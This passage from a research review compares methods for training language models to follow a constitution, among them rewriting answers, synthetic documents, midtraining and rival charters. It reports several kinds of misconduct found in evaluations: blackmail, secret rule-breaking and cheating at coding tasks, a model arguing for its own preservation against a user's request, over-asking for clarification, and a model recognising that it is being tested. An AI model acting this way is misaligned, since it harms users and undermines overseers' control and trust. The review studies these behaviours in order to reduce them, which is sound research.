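The prompt also matters during training. An instruction to be ruthless made the model behave worse when it wrote answers, but putting the same instruction before very good answers during training reduced misconduct further. Good behaviour is harder to predict after such an instruction, so each example probably changed the weights more.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

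Training on scenarios close to the test can hide a problem without solving it. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences do more without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

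The table compares the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same with ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same with ethical reasoning, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the questions | 2% |
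| Advice, without the step that rewrites the answers | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. This is propagation in the sense used for the almanac, because training on examples of a model telling people what to consider changed what the model itself did with access to someone's email.

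Nearly all of the benefit depended on rewriting the answers. Claude first drafted each answer with a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then received the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no additional training.

The rewriting result also helps to rule out the explanation that the advice worked just by making the model think about ethical dilemmas more often. In that case, the first drafts should have worked nearly as well, because they discussed the same dilemmas. The difference lies in how well the answers apply the constitution, or in something else that rewriting changes, such as how often they mention ethics.

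Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar experience with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers recommend using the most capable model only for critique and rewriting if money is short, though they did not test each stage separately. They also describe how sensible examples can teach the wrong rule. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, they trained it on many vague requests where asking was reasonable. It began asking for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?", because the data contained too few requests that the model should simply answer.

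### Testing reasons in small models

Anthropic's datasets differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much the reasons contributed. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this on a much simpler behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths solutions with boxed answers, then asked it about other things, such as gift ideas. In some versions, they added a sentence to the start of every training answer.

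| Training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| With a sentence that doesn't mention boxes | 62.5% |
| With "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, but with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

The sentence that De la Fuente and Conmy added is a stated principle. They call it a reason, but it doesn't explain why anyone should use boxes. In the last row, the researchers excluded the boxed answer from the training signal, so the model was trained to write the principle but not to follow it. It still used boxes almost every time, probably because it had learned to write the sentence and could already act consistently with its context. Inserting the sentence at the start of an answer also made boxes more likely. This kind of training leads a model to write a principle from its weights into its context, where models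 apply principles much better.

The sentence in the second row, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", has nothing to do with boxes, yet it produced more than half of the improvement. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates of 21.5% or more. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Perhaps the model learned to start every answer with the sentence, which then cued the style of answer that had followed it in training. Whatever the cause, a longer or more distinctive answer can help a behaviour spread even if its content is irrelevant. Some of the benefit of ethical reasoning in Claude's training could have come about this way.

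A second test used a better control. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on advice that took the suffering of animals into account. They trained a control model on advice that recommended the same actions for ordinary practical reasons. The first model expressed more concern for animals in new situations than the control model did, and it did not bring up animals in answers about programming. This makes it less likely that any reasons would have worked as well. But the score measured how much concern an answer expressed, which obviously favors a model trained on answers that express concern.

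The same method also strengthened a trait that developers don't want, which suggests that reasons can help a bad principle spread too. When the training answers explained in the first person why the model's continued operation mattered, the model argued for its own preservation more strongly than when the answers gave only operational reasons. In one test, as a university help-desk assistant, it recommended keeping itself available during a migration, even though the user had repeatedly asked for only a short note.

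### Documents about the constitution

Answers to users cover the constitution one case at a time. Kutasov and colleagues also used SDF to teach its contents more generally. The documents imitated ordinary text such as blog posts, podcasts and academic papers, and discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might write about their country's constitution. Some were neutral or critical. The researchers mixed in fictional stories about admirable AI systems, and trained a pretrained model on the mixture before teaching it to chat.

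Training on a large corpus that emphasised the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the researchers increased the amount of text, up to 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed how the AI set boundaries or dealt with criticism in everyday situations, such as a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues believe that showing an AI with good mental health matters, but say that any stories about kind, ethical AI systems might work equally well.

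The researchers compared documents with chats by converting each set of documents into conversations in which someone asks a suitable question and the assistant gives the same information. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and invented parts of it less often. Their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states something new to the model could teach it that assistants make things up. This explanation is plausible but untested.

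Recalling a constitution shows only that a model can repeat it. Models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models had not merely memorised the text. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved recall and conduct independently. Google DeepMind's first models trained on documents could name the traits in their constitution but did not reliably show them in conversation, and the team spent many weeks on the problem before the documents improved behaviour. Even then, the documents helped on most safety tests, while training on chats that displayed the traits helped on all of them. The version of the constitution that finally worked also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them. The team suspects that a bare list of traits had produced documents that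 forced a trait into every situation.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The gap persisted when training also included good answers about the model's values, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the model does not fully identify with Claude. Its answers support at least the narrower claim that it had learned facts about a character more thoroughly than it had learned to answer as that character. The documents may contribute to the gap because they describe Claude from a third party's point of view.

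The benefits persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded several versions of a smaller Claude model for harmless behaviour, and the versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage over the one that was not. This is encouraging, but the rewards favoured much the same conduct as the documents, so they did not train the model against what it had learned.

Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the new training in full, scored 0% on the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover only certain scenarios. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was still running simulations to look for this kind of misconduct in leading models from six companies, including its own.

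### A test on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less success with documents. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and the training that makes a model an assistant. Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, about 340 million tokens. They trained one version on the documents about good conduct and another on those about misconduct, while a third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

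On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the version trained on documents about good conduct ranked first and the version trained on documents about misconduct ranked last, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions with no matching documents. On most tests using ordinary chats, the two kinds of document led to similar behaviour. On tests where the model acted as an agent, including some where it could secretly break rules or cheat at programming tasks, the average scores of all three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

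Surprisingly, in the chat tests, the version trained on documents about good AI conduct and the version trained on documents about AI misconduct both did as well as or better than the version trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the documents about misconduct even led to better behaviour than those about good conduct.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that the documents made alignment more salient, so the model was more likely to notice possible misconduct. Stories in which an AI conceals a security flaw and stories in which it reports one both teach a model what such concealment looks like. Later training could then more quickly teach the model to avoid it. This would also explain why the misconduct documents in *Alignment Pretraining* improved behaviour after the model was trained as an assistant, although that study found no such benefit before that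 training.

It is less clear what would have taught OpenAI's models to avoid misconduct, since their later training rewarded correct answers and working code. Their scores on most tests still improved during that training. A model that has read thousands of scenarios about AI risk should easily recognise another, so the documents may also have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility.

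### Whether the two results conflict

Anthropic and OpenAI tested different kinds of text. Anthropic's documents explained a constitution, and its stories narrated the reasons behind decisions. OpenAI's documents described single scenarios, the choice an AI made in each and why it avoided the alternative, but they contained no general set of principles to connect the cases. OpenAI notes that it did not try documents about its own model spec. The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because Anthropic's larger corpora were about the same size as OpenAI's. But the companies also used different models, different later training and mostly different tests.

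Their results even partly agree on blackmail, which both companies tested. OpenAI's version with good-conduct documents did best, and documents about misconduct also seem to have helped. Salience could therefore account for part of the fall from 65% to 19% in Anthropic's models. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the constitution with equally long documents that discuss the same subjects without endorsing its principles, so their experiment can't show how much of the fall is due to salience.

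Salience is a weaker explanation for values that the usual safety training doesn't address. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals partly for this reason. Training on synthetic documents produced statistically significant changes in how models answered questions about animals, even though there was little existing training on the subject for the documents to make more salient. A model may still already know many arguments for treating animals well, which the documents could have made more prominent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that later training eroded the effect on one of their benchmarks.

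### Rival principles

If the salience explanation is right, documents about opposite principles should have similar effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested something close to this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter, which sets minimum qualifications and then favours crews that have had less work. Another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They trained a control model on unrelated text.

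The researchers then trained each model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task without showing which rule was the reason for the choice. In the test, the two rules led to different choices. The largest of the three main models, GLM-4.5-Air, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after reading about the charter, 37% after unrelated text and 5% after reading about the pursuit of profit. The documents about the charter and about profit moved the model in opposite directions, so at least in this experiment, their content mattered, not just their subject.

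The effect was easy to reverse. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew, the model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation still described the rules correctly and favored rule-following over profit about as often as before, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

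This looks irrational, but Bayes' rule partly defends it. Suppose the documents make a model think that the odds are 9:1 that dispatchers follow the charter. Where the two rules agree, both predict the same choice, so the factor is 1 and even 8,000 such examples leave the odds at 9:1. Now suppose that where the rules disagree, a dispatcher who follows the charter picks the cheap crew 10% of the time and one who pursues profit picks it 90% of the time. Each example of the cheap choice then multiplies the odds by

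0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9

One example makes the odds even, and a second reduces them to 1:9. After 164 examples that all favour profit, a model inferring which rule its examples follow should assign almost all its probability to a rule that favours profit.

But a developer intends a constitution to have authority over the training data, not to be a guess about it. If 164 careless answers slip into a dataset, the model should treat them as violations of the principle rather than evidence that the principle doesn't apply. To do that, it would have to reinterpret the examples in light of the stated principle. Baines and colleagues found no sign of this, but they didn't train the model to give the charter authority over its examples.

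### Rules without demonstrations

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that models had read about but never practised. All the training assignments in this experiment followed the charter, but two of the seven clauses that can decide between crews never affected the outcome. Reading about the charter raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Both models had learned the other five clauses almost perfectly from the assignments alone.

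Half of the documents about the charter contained worked examples, and these demonstrations produced about two thirds of the documents' effect. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on documents that only described the charter, then on the assignments that fit both motives, it followed the charter in 37% of conflicts. This compares with 65% when the documents included worked examples and 22% when the model read unrelated text instead. Descriptions alone therefore had an effect, as in *Tell, Don't Show*, but a smaller one.

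Telling a trained Gemma 3 27B to follow the charter, by name only, made no significant difference to its crew assignments, while putting the full list of rules in the prompt improved them significantly. The model had learned enough to answer questions about the charter, but the name alone did not get it to apply that knowledge when assigning a crew.

In another experiment, the researchers took a model that reasons in writing and trained it with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, instead of on examples. The model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the cheaper crew anyway. It is unclear whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. Differences in the rewards weaken the contrast with Anthropic's result. The reward here fitted both motives, while Anthropic rewarded the harmless behaviour described in its constitution.

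The charter was also a hard case by design. The researchers invented its rules, which concern matters such as how often a crew has deferred work, so that earlier knowledge would not interfere. A model trained on an explanation of why blackmail is wrong can connect it with much that the model has already learned about threats and privacy, which may be why Anthropic's principles spread further. Baines and colleagues add that they trained most versions only once and used public methods, which are probably worse than those AI companies have.

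### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on different sets of documents, then train every copy the same way. One set would explain a constitution and the reasons for it. A second would explain an equally decent constitution that sometimes requires different conduct. For example, if an AI discovers falsified safety records, one constitution might require it to tell the regulator and the other to raise the matter only within the company. A third set would discuss the same dilemmas at the same length without taking a side.

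| Training documents | If the model learns the principle | If the topic becomes salient |
|---|---|---|
| First constitution | Tells the regulator | Notices the problem, with no new preference about whom to tell |
| Rival constitution | Raises it internally | The same |
| Discussion that takes no side | No consistent change | The same |

A fourth group, made up of scenarios like those OpenAI used, would test whether its choice of documents explains its negative result. These scenarios would show the first constitution's verdicts without its principles. If the first group changed the model's behaviour as an agent and the fourth did not, the type of document would explain OpenAI's result. The test should include clauses that no example demonstrates, and the researchers should repeat it after adding a few examples that violate the constitution.

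*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses a design that could help show whether models learn principles. The researchers train models on one value at a time and record how well each value v₁ transfers to every other value v₂ in a matrix, G(v₁, v₂). If training mainly makes ethics salient, training on any value should improve most of the others by similar amounts. If models learn principles, the gains should be largest where one value gives a reason for another.

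None of this would show that a model had learned the reasons as well as the rules. To test that, researchers could train separate models on two sets of documents that state the same rule but justify it differently. One set might forbid deception because it takes away people's ability to decide for themselves, and the other because it exposes a company to lawsuits. The models would then face a case that the rule's wording doesn't settle, such as a sales chart that is legally safe but likely to mislead. A model that had learned the first reason should redraw the chart, while one that had learned only the second would have no reason to.

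Researchers could use the randomly named AI in Anthropic's test to check whether such training changes what a model learned from fiction. They could train a model on documents about Claude but not on stories about other AI systems, then repeat the test with the AI named Claude and with it named at random. If misconduct fell only when the AI was called Claude, the model would have learned how one character behaves. If it fell equally under other names, the principles would have changed what the model expects of AI systems in general.
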